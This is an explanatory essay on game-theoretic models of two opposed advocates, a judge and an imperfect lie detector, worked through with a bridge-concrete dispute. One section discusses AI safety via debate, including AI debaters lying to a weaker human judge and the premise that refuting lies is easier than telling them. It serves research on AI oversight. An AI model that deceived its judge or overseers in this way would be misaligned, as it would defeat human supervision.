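# Competing advocates whose lies are detected only some of the time

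## Two advocates, one judge and a detector that misses some lies

A court that hears two opposed experts has two protections against false testimony. Each expert can contradict the other, and the court can check what they say. Both protections are incomplete, because an expert cannot always prove his opponent wrong and a check catches only some false statements. Economists, political scientists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have each studied parts of this arrangement. Two questions concern the arrangement as a whole. The first is whether the check and the opponent's rebuttal replace each other, so that a court with one gains little from the other, or whether each makes the other more useful. The second is how checking only one of the experts affects the honesty of both.

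In a hypothetical dispute over a bridge, the owner claims that the contractor poured weaker concrete than the contract required, and the contractor denies it. Each side calls an engineer who saw the laboratory's strength tests at the time. The judge never saw the tests, and parts of the file have since gone missing. Her clerk compares the engineers' statements with the surviving records and catches four in ten of the false ones.

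The engineers are *advocates*, who know the truth, or more of it than the judge does, and who each want a particular answer chosen. The *judge* wants the true answer. (Economists call the two roles "sender" and "receiver".) Suppose that the concrete was too weak, but the contractor's engineer testifies that the samples taken in March passed. He has told a *lie*, a claim he knows to be false. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, also defines lying by what the speaker believes, regardless of his intentions or the audience's reaction. This makes the term narrower than "misleading". An engineer who truthfully reports the samples that passed and omits the others has not lied, so there is no lie for the clerk to detect.

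The clerk is the *detector*. A *flag* is the detector's mark on a claim, and the *detection rate*, p, is the probability that it flags a given lie, here 0.4. The detector never flags true claims, so a flagged claim must be a lie, while an unflagged claim may be true or a lie that the clerk missed. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, Min and Ederer (2025) also assume in their main model that the detector never flags true claims, and they find that the model's central insights still hold when it sometimes does. Their examples of detection include journalists who check politicians, inspections before a sale, and facts that surface during a trial and contradict a witness.

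The owner's engineer can answer the lie with a *rebuttal*, which is a contradiction of the claim. Sometimes he has a copy of the March results to give the judge, but sometimes he has only his word. The *rebuttal strength*, r, is the probability that he can prove the claim is a lie, assumed here to be 0.5. The contractor's engineer also had the option to *concede*, which means admitting that the other side was right and losing the case. If his lie is exposed, he may lose clients or his licence as well as the case. That additional loss is the *penalty*, c.

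How often he lies depends on how the judge interprets his testimony, which in turn depends on how often engineers in his position lie. Game theorists handle this circularity with an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies and beliefs in which nobody gains by changing his own strategy alone. In the version Sobel uses, the judge's beliefs must also follow from the advocates' strategies by the ordinary rules of probability wherever those rules apply. Universal honesty is not an equilibrium if the judge has no clerk and the owner's engineer has no proof. Suppose every engineer with a bad case conceded. One who denied the fault instead would leave the judge with two contradictory statements and no way to tell which was true. He would win perhaps half the time, whereas conceding wins him nothing, so he would deny it.

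### Claims that cost nothing and claims that nobody can fake

Most theory of strategic communication makes one of two assumptions about claims. In *cheap talk*, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modeled in 1982, an advocate can make any claim without penalty, and the claim proves nothing. In *verifiable disclosure*, which dates to 1981 papers by Grossman and by Milgrom, an advocate can withhold information but cannot fake it. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, describes these as "two extremes in a continuum of possibilities".

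The extremes lead to opposite results when the advocate's interest clashes sharply with the judge's. At one extreme, the contractor's engineer has an authentic laboratory report that grades the concrete from one to five, and he can choose only whether to show it. If the grade is a five, he shows it. A judge who sees no report can therefore rule out a five, so an engineer with a four does better by showing his report than by letting her assume something worse. The same reasoning applies to a three and then to a two. Only an engineer with a one has no reason to show his report, so the judge can infer the grade even when he stays silent. Economists call this process unravelling. At the other extreme, there is no report and the judge has only the engineer's word, so he will claim a five whatever the truth is. The judge then has no reason to listen, an outcome called babbling.

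Partial detection falls between cheap talk and disclosure. Kartik's model attaches a cost to lying. When that cost is zero, the model reduces to cheap talk, and as it grows without limit, the advocate comes close to telling the truth. The first source of such costs he lists is a random check that carries a penalty, such as a tax audit. Sobel's formal model treats disclosure as the opposite extreme from cheap talk, a game in which a false claim costs so much that no advocate would ever make one.

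A detector makes lying riskier for the advocate, and the judge also learns something about the case from a flag. Min and Ederer isolate this second effect by assuming that the advocate does not mind exposure for its own sake, so a flag matters only because it changes what the receiver believes. Balbuzanov (2019), in *Lies and consequences*, suggests that a model of detection can explain why lying harms the liar, which other models simply assume. The distinction matters in practice because a fact-checker with no power to punish may still inform the judge, and a large penalty may keep an advocate honest even if the detector seldom has anything to flag.

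Rebuttal also ranges from cheap talk to verifiable disclosure. An opponent who merely contradicts a claim offers more cheap talk, while one who produces the March results makes a verifiable disclosure. The strength of rebuttal is then the probability that the opponent has evidence he can disclose.

### A test for substitutes and complements

The *error rate* is the probability that the judge chooses the false answer. Comparing two safeguards requires the error rate in four situations: with neither safeguard, with each alone, and with both. Two safeguards are *substitutes* if together they reduce the error rate by less than the sum of their separate reductions, and *complements* if they reduce it by more.

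*When are signals complements or substitutes?* (Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer, 2013) sets a stricter standard for two sources of information. They are complements only if each is more valuable when the other is available, and substitutes only if each is less valuable. Either condition must hold in every decision problem, whereas the error-rate test concerns a single kind of decision. The error-rate test also counts errors after the advocates have adjusted to the safeguards, which matters a good deal.

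In the bridge example, suppose the detection rate is 0.4, the rebuttal strength is 0.5, and the engineer on the wrong side always lies. He loses if either safeguard exposes him. Otherwise, the judge has two equally credible statements and can do no better than guess at random. Without safeguards, she errs half the time. With the clerk alone, 60% of lies go unexposed and the error rate falls to 30%, a reduction of 20 percentage points. With the possibility of proof alone, it falls to 25%, a reduction of 25 points. If the clerk's misses are independent of the opponent's, using both safeguards leaves 30% of lies unexposed and an error rate of 15%. This reduction of 35 points is smaller than the 45 points the separate reductions add up to, so the safeguards are substitutes.

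The ten points are missing because both safeguards catch some of the same lies, and exposing a lie twice doesn't help the judge. If the clerk and the opponent relied on the same surviving records, they would catch more of the same lies and the shortfall would grow. If they always caught different lies, the joint reduction would reach 45, which is the maximum as long as the engineer lies regardless of the safeguards, one exposure decides the case, and neither safeguard helps the other find lies.

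Now suppose the engineer can choose whether to lie or concede. Winning is worth 1 to him, conceding is worth 0, and exposure carries a penalty of 0.4. An unexposed liar wins half the time, so the engineer's expected payoff from lying is 0.5 times the probability of escaping exposure, minus 0.4 times the probability of exposure.

| Safeguards | Lies exposed | Error rate if he always lies | What lying is worth to him (penalty 0.4) | Error rate if he chooses |
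|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 50% | +0.50 | 50% |
| Detector only | 40% | 30% | +0.14 | 30% |
| Provable rebuttal only | 50% | 25% | +0.05 | 25% |
| Both | 70% | 15% | −0.13 | 0% |

He still gains by lying against either safeguard alone, but against both he does not and therefore concedes. The joint reduction is now the full 50 points, more than the 45-point sum of the separate reductions, so the same detector and rebuttal have become complements. A harsher penalty does not strengthen this effect. At a penalty of 0.6, the prospect of a provable rebuttal is enough to make him concede, so the clerk adds nothing and the two safeguards are substitutes again. The answer to the first question therefore depends on what the liar stands to lose, as well as on the detection rate and the strength of the rebuttal.

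### Debate as a way of supervising AI

Debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems, also uses two advocates and a judge. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues explain that as AI systems match or exceed people on many tasks, people may find it hard to judge what the systems do, and a second capable system could point out flaws in the first one's work. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set out the original rules in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems receive a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge, who may know far less than either system, then picks a winner, and one system's gain is the other's loss.

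The proposal assumes, as Irving and colleagues put it, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In one of their examples, Alice announces how many prime numbers there are below a million. The judge cannot count them, so Alice must also say how many there are below half a million, which fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of the two half counts must also be false, and Bob points to it. Alice divides that half in turn, and Bob points again. After about twenty divisions they disagree over one number. To catch the lie, the judge only has to check Alice's addition and whether that number is prime.

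Irving and colleagues treat the premise as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and not others. They note that debate can't determine how a coin landed if nobody ever reveals the coin. In the bridge case, this corresponds to a rebuttal strength of zero, which leaves the judge guessing. They also worry that a judge may keep believing a falsehood she already holds, whatever the opponent can show. In their one experiment, an image classifier acted as judge and the honest player usually won, but the players couldn't lie about the evidence and could mislead only by choosing which pixels to reveal.

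Unlike in a trial, the systems in their version of debate choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so the rules don't force either to defend a falsehood. Many experiments assign the sides instead, which brings them closer to the two engineers but creates another problem. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, point out that a debater with the wrong answer is lying only if it believes the answer is wrong. If it sincerely believes the answer, it might argue as well as its opponent, and the premise would no longer apply.

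In their 2018 debate proposal, Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to punish misleading conduct that the other side exposes. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023) describes the proposal as having judges automatically vote against a debater caught in a lie. The bridge example uses this automatic rule, so an exposed liar always loses the case.

### Two literatures with little overlap

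Most models of detectable lies have one sender. In *Why Us and not Them?* (March 2025), Andreottola and Louis-Sidois note that the theory of cheap talk with detectable deception "focuses on a unique sender". Their own model is an exception, with two politicians and a fact-checker who examines one of them. In the papers by Balbuzanov and by Min and Ederer, a single informed party makes a claim. If the claim is false, the receiver learns this with some probability. These two models have no opponent, so rebuttal strength is zero and they cannot show how rebuttal and detection combine.

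Most models of competing senders have no detector, and Kovařík and Carey (2019) illustrate why a theorist might omit one in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*. They model debate mathematically and measure its failures by the distance between the winning answer and the truth, which for a yes-or-no question amounts to counting errors. In the simplified game they analyse, the debaters reveal individual facts about the world, and the judge can verify one fact per debate. Kovařík and Carey exclude lies from the analysis because they reason that no debater would do well to tell one if the opponent can point it out and the judge can test and penalise it.

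Their argument holds if the check always catches a lie once the opponent has identified which statement to check. The judge in the bridge case has a less reliable check. The owner's engineer may tell the clerk exactly which statement to look up, but if the March file is among the missing records, the lie will go undetected.

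## Theory: one advocate facing an imperfect detector

Suppose the judge in the bridge case now hears only the contractor's engineer, and her clerk still catches some of his lies. Before he testifies, she thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the concrete was sound. She will find for the contractor if she puts that chance at 0.5 or higher after his testimony. The engineer wants that verdict whether or not the concrete was sound.

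In a model that Min and Ederer first circulated in 2022, better detection doesn't help the judge until the clerk catches well over half of all lies, because the engineer offsets the improvement by lying more.

### How more detection can produce more lies

Their model builds on *Bayesian persuasion*, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011. The advocate commits in advance to how often he will lie. For example, the engineer might work for a testing firm that fixes its reporting rule before it tests anything and cannot depart from it once the result is in. The judge knows the rule but not the test result.

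Without a clerk, the firm does best by reporting sound concrete truthfully and lying about weak concrete as often as it can while the judge still believes its reports. In 100 cases, the concrete is sound in 30 and weak in 70. The firm can add at most 30 false reports of "sound" to the 30 true ones, so it lies in 30 of the 70 weak cases, a rate of 0.429. The judge accepts all 60 reports, half of which are false.

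Now the clerk starts catching 20% of lies. If the firm kept to its old rule, he would expose six of the 30 false reports, and an unflagged "sound" would be true in 30 cases out of 54. That is more credibility than the firm needs, so it lies more often, in 37.5 of the 70 weak cases (a rate of 0.536). The clerk exposes 7.5 of those lies and 30 get through, as before. The contractor still wins 60% of the time.

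To keep 30 lies unexposed, the firm must lie at a rate of 0.429/(1 − p). That rate reaches 1 when the detection rate p is 0.571. The firm then lies in all 70 weak cases and cannot lie more often if detection improves further. The table follows from Min and Ederer's formulas, except for the last column, which shows what the clerk would achieve if the firm never adjusted.

| Detection rate | Lies when concrete is weak | Lies when concrete is sound | Contractor wins | Error rate | Error rate without adjustment |
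|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.9% | 0% | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 53.6% | 0% | 60% | 30% | 24% |
| 0.4 | 71.4% | 0% | 60% | 30% | 18% |
| 0.571 | 100% | 0% | 60% | 30% | 12.9% |
| 0.8 | 95.2% | 55.6% | 46.7% | 16.7% | 6% |

The judge would also have an error rate of 30% if she ignored the testimony and always found for the owner, so a detector that catches fewer than 57.1% of lies does not help her. This threshold rises with her initial scepticism. When she needs only even odds, it equals one minus the prior odds of soundness, here 1 − 0.3/0.7. A detector would start to help at 18% if she began with a 0.45 chance of soundness, and at 89% if she began with 0.1.

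Above the threshold, the firm begins to lie about sound concrete too, because the clerk now exposes too many of its false reports of "sound". A truthful report of "weak" never draws a flag, so the firm would like the judge to find for the contractor even after hearing "weak". To achieve this, it also reports "weak" in some of the cases where the concrete is sound. If the clerk catches that lie, the judge learns that the concrete is sound and the contractor wins anyway. If he misses it, the judge can't distinguish the report from a truthful "weak", and the firm mixes the two so that an unflagged "weak" leaves her at even odds. At a detection rate of 0.8, this wins 46.7% of cases, against 44% if the firm reported "sound" every time. The judge gains from better detection in this range, but the firm hardly becomes more honest about weak concrete. It tells the truth in fewer than 5% of weak cases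 at any detection rate below 100%.

The clerk does even worse if the firm can make more kinds of statement. Suppose it can report that the concrete is "sound or weak", which is always true. It can then say this in every sound case and in 42.9% of the weak ones, and admit weakness in the rest. It wins 60% of cases without lying, so even a perfect lie detector is useless. Min and Ederer find the same with three or more possible states and a judge who still makes a yes-or-no decision. For example, a firm that grades concrete from one to five could report both a one and a five as a three, and the clerk could not tell from a flag on the three which it was.

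### Without a binding promise

Once the firm knows that the concrete is weak, it would rather report "sound" every time than follow its rule and do so 53.6% of the time. A witness in court has usually made no promise that could stop him from lying every time, so commitment is the hardest assumption to justify in the bridge case.

Min and Ederer therefore let the commitment bind only with some probability. At a detection rate of 0.2, the firm has to be honest about weak concrete 46.4% of the time to stay credible. A firm free of its promise is never honest about it, so the promise must bind at least 46.4% of the time for the compensation to work. This requirement falls as detection improves, so better detection can hurt the judge. Suppose the promise binds 30% of the time. While the detection rate is below 0.388, the judge disbelieves even unflagged reports of "sound", and her error rate falls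 from 30% to about 18% as detection improves. Just above 0.388, those reports become just credible enough for her to believe, so the firm's lies work again and her error rate jumps back to 30%.

Her gains below 0.388 arise because a firm with sound concrete, knowing that she does not believe "sound", reports "weak" and hopes the clerk will catch it lying. This behavior is hard to imagine in a courtroom. It occurs in the model because the clerk can expose lies but cannot confirm true reports.

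In Levkun's (2022) *Communication with Strategic Fact-Checking*, a successful check shows whether the claim is true or false, and a failed one shows nothing. The advocate makes no commitment. In the bridge case, an engineer with sound concrete says so and hopes for a check, and an engineer with weak concrete makes the same claim because he has nothing to lose. The judge finds for the contractor only when a check confirms the claim, so if 40% of checks succeed, the contractor wins 12% of cases (0.4 × 0.3). More checking here raises the average payoff of both the advocate and the judge because it lets honest engineers prove their case, but it still does not deter dishonest ones unless checks never fail.

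Levkun's checker also has its own goals and pays for each check. It checks either as much as it can or not at all, depending on the cost. A checker who wants the contractor to lose would never check in this example, because the judge already leans that way. One who wants him to win may check even when a checker who shares the judge's interests would find it too expensive. At intermediate costs, the judge learns less from two checkers than from one, because each leaves some of the work to the other.

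Detection does reduce lying in a 2018 model by Wioletta Dziuda and Christian Salas, which also has no commitment and a complete conflict of interest. In this model the truth can take many values, so some advocates have something to lose if they are caught lying. *Cheap talk and Lie detection* (Sadakane and Tam, 2022) describes the model's equilibrium. Advocates with the worst facts claim to have the best, while those with middling or good facts tell the truth. The judge discounts high claims because some come from liars, and when she sees a flag she concludes that the facts are bad.

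A worked example shows why engineers with middling concrete tell the truth. Suppose the concrete's strength is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The judge makes an award equal to the strength she expects, and the engineer wants the highest average award. At a detection rate of 0.4, engineers whose concrete is below 0.43 lie and claim a strength above 0.57. The judge treats every unflagged claim above 0.57 as 0.57, and she values an exposed liar's concrete at 0.21, the average among liars. A lie therefore brings an average award of 0.6 × 0.57 + 0.4 × 0.21, or about 0.43. An engineer whose concrete has a strength of 0.5 gets 0.5 by telling the truth, so he does better not to lie. Raising the detection rate to 0.8 lowers the average award from a lie to 0.25, and the share of engineers who lie falls from 43% to 25%.

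So commitment explains much of the disagreement. Min and Ederer's firm chooses one lying rate for all its cases and raises it as far as it can without losing the judge's trust. In Dziuda and Salas's model, each engineer compares a lie with the truth in his own case, and better detection makes the lie worth less. But cheap-talk games have many equilibria, and Dziuda and Salas's conclusion depends on two assumptions about the judge's beliefs after unexpected events, which leave only one informative equilibrium.

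### When the advocate wants only a little more than the truth

All these advocates want as much as they can get. The advocate in Balbuzanov's *Lies and consequences* instead wants the judge to overshoot the truth by a fixed amount, the bias b, and loses if she overshoots by more. In one of the paper's illustrations, the advocate is a witness, and a lawyer takes the judge's role by deciding how prominently to use the testimony. The witness may want slightly more prominence than his knowledge deserves, but not want the whole trial to depend on him.

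Suppose knowledge and prominence both run from 0 to 1, the bias is 0.2, and each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual prominence and the prominence it wants. An honest witness gets 0.2 less prominence than he wants, so his loss is 0.04. The lawyer responds to a flagged lie by setting prominence to the opposite extreme, which is 1 if the witness falsely claimed knowledge below 0.5 and 0 if he falsely claimed knowledge above it.

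Suppose a witness's knowledge is 0.1 and he wants a prominence of 0.3. If he claims 0.3 and the detector misses the lie, he gets what he wants. If it catches him, he gets a prominence of 1, a loss of 0.49. At a detection rate of 0.4, his expected loss is 0.196, nearly five times the 0.04 he loses by being honest. Claiming 0.5 is a better lie because he gets a prominence of 0 if caught, but its expected loss is still 0.06. He therefore tells the truth, as does every other witness.

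With a bias of 0.2, universal honesty is an equilibrium at any detection rate from 20% to about 87%. With a bias of 0.1, the range is about 4% to 98%. At a bias of 0.25, it narrows to only 50%, and with a larger bias universal honesty is impossible at any detection rate below 100%.

Honesty breaks down when detection gets too good because a witness can then lie in order to be caught. At a detection rate of 0.95, a witness with knowledge of 0.8 wants a prominence of 1. He claims 0.3, which will almost certainly draw a flag and so give him the prominence he wants. The lawyer cannot prevent this by giving every exposed liar a prominence of 0. A witness who knows nothing would get 0 for telling the truth, so he would risk nothing by trying a small lie, which could succeed unless detection were certain.

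Vague claims solve the problem. A witness can say that his knowledge lies between 0.8 and 1, and the lawyer can treat the lower figure as his actual claim. With a bias of 0.2, full honesty is then possible at any detection rate of 20% or more. In Min and Ederer's model, the same vagueness made the detector useless, as the firm used it to hide bad cases among good ones. It matters here that the witness partly shares the lawyer's interest, and so does not want the lawyer to believe just anything that flatters him.

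### What a flag costs the liar

Balbuzanov's honest equilibrium depends on the lawyer responding harshly to a flag. Since nobody lies in that equilibrium, flags never occur, so the rules of probability do not restrict what the lawyer may believe on seeing one, and he can assume whatever is most damaging. If he made a moderate guess, the witness would have less to fear. The model also does not rule out less honest equilibria at the same detection rate, so it shows that honesty is possible but does not predict it.

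If checking costs money, a judge who knows that everyone is honest has no reason to pay for it, but once she stops checking, nothing deters advocates from lying. In the model of Sadakane and Tam, where the judge decides whether to inspect a claim after hearing it, inspection helps her only if some advocates lie. When all states are equally likely, in her best equilibrium advocates with poor facts imitate those with good ones, and she inspects these high claims at random. Everyone in between makes a vague but truthful claim, which she does not inspect. What she learns from the inspections is worth exactly what they cost, so her whole gain comes from the advocates in the middle, whom the risk of inspection keeps honest.

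None of these models includes a penalty for exposure itself. Min and Ederer acknowledge that such a penalty would create a trade-off that largely works against their result. Adding the penalty c to their numerical case shows how large it must be to deter lying. When the concrete is weak, a lie wins the case, worth 1, with probability 1 − p and incurs the penalty c with probability p. Below the 57.1% threshold, the firm therefore lies exactly as often as before if c is less than (1 − p)/p, and never lies if c is greater.

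At a detection rate of 0.2, the penalty must exceed four times the value of the case, and at 0.4 it must exceed 1.5 times that value. The second figure is twice what would be needed in the original bridge dispute if only the clerk could expose lies, because there the other engineer's contradiction left an unexposed liar with only an even chance of winning.

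## Theory: two opposed advocates and no detector

Suppose the owner's engineer testifies again, but the judge no longer has a clerk. Both engineers know whether the concrete was sound, and neither has any documents. Whatever the truth is, the contractor's engineer says "sound" and the owner's engineer says "weak".

The judge learns nothing from this, and no change to the procedure would help her. Whatever rule she uses to reach a verdict from the engineers' statements, they are playing a game in which one side's win is the other's loss. Both can say anything without penalty, so the game is the same whether the concrete was sound or weak. Such a game has a single value, here the chance of winning that the contractor's side can guarantee itself and the owner's side can stop it from exceeding. The contractor therefore wins equally often with sound concrete and with weak. If the judge starts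 with a 0.3 chance of soundness, she errs at least 30% of the time, which is no better than ruling the concrete weak without a hearing. The argument covers any order of speaking and any number of rounds, so a right of reply doesn't help if the reply is only words. Vaccari (2023), in *Competition in Costly Talk*, likewise notes that no information gets through when senders with conflicting interests can lie without penalty.

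Competition can reveal something only if at least one of these assumptions fails. The judge may have a third option, the advocates may want less than total victory, one of them may have proof, or lying may have greater drawbacks than telling the truth.

### A contradiction does not identify the liar

Suppose the judge expects both engineers to be honest and then hears "sound" from one and "weak" from the other. She knows that one of them lied, but not which. If she might rule for the contractor, his engineer gains by lying when the concrete is weak. If she will certainly rule for the owner, the owner's engineer gains by lying when the concrete is sound. So at least one engineer has a reason to lie, however she responds.

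She could deter both if she had a decision that both disliked. Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou (2021), in *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk*, call this a uniform punishment. In their example, two experts run the same test, which puts the probability of some fact at either 0.3 or 0.6, and each is tempted to misreport the result. If their reports clash, the decision-maker cannot tell which is true, so she assumes a probability of 0.4 and takes a compromise action. This leaves a liar worse off than honesty would have, whichever result he saw. However, both experts in this model want the same thing. The result extends to a second expert whose preferences lie between the first expert's and the decision-maker's, but the two engineers are much further apart than that, and any verdict that punishes one rewards the other.

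A third option also matters in *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (Teja, Ghalme and Gujar, 2026). Two sellers each know only the quality of their own product, and the buyer can refuse both. She can always design a rule for choosing that makes truthful reporting an equilibrium, provided she commits to it in advance. The judge in the bridge case could also announce a rule, but with only two verdicts available, it would have the same problem as any other rule.

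Another witness would help her more. Vaccari points out that with three or more perfectly informed witnesses, honesty can be an equilibrium because a lone dissenter gives himself away. Honesty is no longer an equilibrium if witnesses on the same side can agree on a lie beforehand.

### Advocates who want only somewhat more than the truth

Many of the experts in this literature, like the witness in Balbuzanov's model, want the judge's decision to differ from the truth, but only by a limited amount. Suppose the judge must set damages for a loss between 0 and 100. If two experts both want an award a little above the true loss, she can adopt the lower of their figures. As long as one is honest, the other gains nothing by exaggerating, and neither wants to understate the loss.

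This works only if they report simultaneously. If they speak in turn, the first can inflate his figure slightly, and the second, who also wants a higher award, has no reason to correct him. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan published papers on both cases in 2001. Atakan and colleagues summarise them as showing that perfectly informed experts can reveal everything when they report simultaneously but not in sequence.

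*A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) covers the sequential case. It finds that a second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction and always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. With opposite biases, adding a chance for rebuttal can bring out the whole truth. The rebuttal consists only of words, so this result does not carry over to advocates who want a particular verdict regardless of the truth.

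Battaglini (1999), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, derives the exact condition for full revelation when experts have opposite biases and report simultaneously. In the damages example, the two biases must add up to no more than 50, half the range of possible losses. Say the owner's expert wants an award 20 above the true loss and the contractor's expert wants one 15 below it. The judge hears 80 from the first and 60 from the second. In one of Battaglini's equilibria, she awards nothing. That hurts the owner's expert. It also hurts the contractor's expert if he was the liar, because the true loss was then 80 and he wanted an award of 65. The judge can punish both experts this way only because neither wants the award moved as far as possible in his favored direction.

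To justify the award, though, the judge must believe the loss was zero when one expert puts it at 80 and the other at 60. Battaglini considers such beliefs implausible and tests them by giving each expert a small chance of an honest mistake. Two different figures then don't prove that anyone lied. The judge will settle on an award near or between them, and at least one expert gains by shading his figure. Battaglini shows that honest reporting by both experts never survives this test when there is a single quantity to estimate. If both biases are large, no other fully revealing equilibrium survives it either.

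The result changes when there are two quantities to estimate. Suppose a city must decide how much to strengthen the bridge and how long to close it. A steel supplier wants too much strengthening but agrees with the city about the closure, while a haulage firm wants too short a closure but agrees about the strengthening. The city can ask the supplier about the closure and the haulage firm about the strengthening, so neither can gain by lying. Their reports can't contradict each other because they answer different questions, so the city never has to work out who lied, and small mistakes do no harm.

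Battaglini extends this to experts who are biased on both matters. For each expert, there is some trade-off between the two quantities along which his best choice is also the city's, and the other expert's report can restrict him to it. In his 2002 paper, Battaglini described full revelation as possible in general, however large the conflict of interest. The exception is when the two experts' biases lie along the same line. This is the case for two engineers who want opposite verdicts on a single question, so his method cannot help their judge.

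### Evidence that advocates can withhold but not fake

Proof solves the problem of identifying the liar. Suppose both engineers have the authentic laboratory report. The contractor's engineer will produce it if it shows sound concrete, and the owner's engineer will produce it if it shows weak concrete. The judge no longer has to infer bad news from silence, as she did with a single advocate, because one of the two opposed advocates always wants the truth known. Vaccari credits Paul Milgrom and John Roberts (1986) with showing that a decision-maker can then "rely on the information of the interested parties" and always choose correctly.

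Silence matters again if the evidence may be missing. Suppose the judge begins with even odds. When the concrete is weak, the owner's engineer can prove it 80% of the time. When it is sound, the contractor's engineer can prove it 50% of the time. If neither offers proof, the judge should find for the contractor, because proof is more often missing when the concrete is sound. She errs only when the concrete is weak and the owner's engineer has no proof, which is 10% of all cases. If she tossed a coin whenever proof was missing, she would err in 17.5% of all cases. The burden of proof thus falls on the engineer who is more likely to have evidence if he is right.

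In 1998, Hyun Song Shin compared this adversarial procedure with one in which the judge investigates herself. In his model, the advocates do not always know the truth, and the judge is on average as well informed as they are. Shin found that the adversarial procedure worked better. According to Vaccari, however, he warned that this result depended heavily on the assumption that advocates cannot fake evidence.

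### When larger lies cost more

Vaccari's own model drops that assumption. It can be applied to two engineers who know exactly how far the concrete's strength was above or below the contract minimum. Each privately reports a figure for this difference, and the judge sees only the two reports. She wants to find for the contractor if the true figure is zero or higher. An engineer loses nothing by reporting the true figure, but loses more the further the report is from it.

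Unlike the penalty c in the bridge example, this cost falls on a lying advocate whether or not anyone exposes him. Vaccari means it to cover the effort of misrepresenting the facts and the expected damage to the liar's reputation. A lie can damage his reputation only if someone may eventually find out, so the model may include some detection after the verdict, but the judge receives no flag before it.

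In one of Vaccari's numerical cases, each engineer gains 1 from winning and loses an amount equal to the distance between his report and the truth. Their positions are symmetric, so when their reports point to opposite verdicts, the judge follows the more extreme one. Suppose the true figure is +0.25. If the owner's engineer expects his opponent to be honest, he can win by reporting just below −0.25, which loses him about 0.5. The contractor's engineer foresees this and exaggerates upwards, so the owner's engineer needs a bigger lie. The escalation stops when the contractor's engineer reports +0.75. To beat that, the owner's engineer would have to lose more than he gains from winning, so he tells the truth instead. But then the contractor's engineer has no need to exaggerate and would rather be honest too, so the same reasoning starts again.

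Each engineer therefore has to be unpredictable. In equilibrium, each tells the truth half the time. When they lie, the contractor's engineer picks a figure at random between +0.25 and +0.75, and the owner's engineer picks one between −0.75 and −0.25. For the owner's engineer, a report of −0.5 wins 75% of the time and costs 0.75, so on average he does no better than if he had conceded. The contractor's engineer lies even though he is in the right, because the truth would win him only half his cases. A report of +0.5 raises that to 75% at a cost of 0.25, so on average he does exactly as well as he would by telling the truth.

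When both reports are positive or both are negative, one engineer has spoken against his own interest, and the judge can believe him. When the signs differ, she knows that at least one report is false but not which. At a true figure of +0.25, the owner's engineer lies half the time and three-quarters of his lies succeed, so the judge errs 37.5% of the time. The other rows of the table follow from Vaccari's formulas in the same way.

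| Distance of true strength from the contract minimum | Each engineer tells the truth | Judge errs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 48% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 37.5% |
| 0.4 | 80% | 18% |
| 0.5 or more | 100% | 0% |

If all figures within 0.5 of the minimum are equally likely, the judge errs in a third of these close cases. She would err in half of them if only the contractor's engineer testified. In the equilibrium that suits him best, he reports +0.5 for every figure in that range, and she accepts the report because it is as likely to be right as wrong. An opponent who has no proof can therefore still reduce errors, provided that advocates lose a lot by lying.

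If the cost of lying rises faster than the size of the lie, large lies become more common than small ones. Making a large lie slightly larger then adds a lot to its cost, so an engineer will consider it only if it beats many more of his opponent's reports. The opponent's reports must therefore cluster at the extreme end.

When the engineers differ, the judge divides the burden of proof unequally. For every report by one engineer, there is a report by the other that would just offset it. Suppose lying costs the contractor's engineer twice as much as before. If the true figure were zero, he would find it worthwhile to claim at most +0.5, while his opponent would go as low as −1. The judge treats these claims as offsetting each other, so the engineer with the lower cost of lying has to make the more extreme claim. Vaccari also finds that raising one sender's cost of lying makes the other reveal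 more, as Kartik, Lee and Suen found for senders with imperfect information.

These results depend on which equilibrium the players reach, and in some others the judge never errs. For instance, the contractor's engineer might report +1 whenever the true figure is between 0 and +1, a lie too big to be worth telling if the concrete were weak, while the owner's engineer always tells the truth. This equilibrium requires the judge to find for the owner if both report +0.25, even though the owner's own engineer has conceded the case. Vaccari argues that she should assume, wherever possible, that only one sender has departed from his expected behaviour. She would then believe the owner's engineer, and the contractor's engineer could win without exaggerating. No equilibrium in which she is always right is consistent with this assumption, unless at least one sender can stay silent without losing anything.

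Vaccari concludes that Shin's warning was justified. As long as advocates can fake evidence at a finite cost, the adversarial procedure still produces some errors, and a judge who investigates for herself may do better.

### True reports at convenient times

Advocates can also mislead a judge by choosing when to tell her the truth. In *Timely Persuasion with Opposing Senders* (Gundogan and Bastopcu, 2026), two senders watch a condition that keeps changing. Everything they report is true, but each chooses how often to report good news and bad news, within a budget.

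Suppose a bridge alternates between being fit and unfit for lorries, and an official has to track its condition. It is unfit 60% of the time, so without reports she treats it as unfit. If she follows the reports, she relies on the latest one until another arrives. A haulier wants her to think the bridge is fit. He would like to report promptly when it is fit and rarely when it is unfit, but if he reported too little bad news, she would do better to ignore him. When he is the only one reporting, he therefore reports just enough bad news to keep her listening. She is right 60% of the time, the same as with no reports.

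If residents who want her to think the bridge is unfit also send reports, their bad news helps the haulier at first. He no longer has to supply that news himself and can spend more of his budget on good news. Further reports hurt him only after the residents have supplied all the bad news she needs. The residents therefore do best either to stay silent or to spend their whole budget.

In Gundogan and Bastopcu's numerical case, the haulier has a budget of 2. If the residents have less than 2, they stay silent and the official's accuracy stays at 60%. At exactly 2, silence and full reporting are equally good for the residents, but full reporting raises the official's accuracy to 65.7%. As their budget grows further, it approaches 76%. If the haulier's budget is below about 1.16, the residents stay silent whatever their own budget. When the two budgets total 8, the official does best if the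 haulier has 3.5 and the residents 4.5, which makes her right 73.5% of the time. If either side has too little, her accuracy falls back to 60%.

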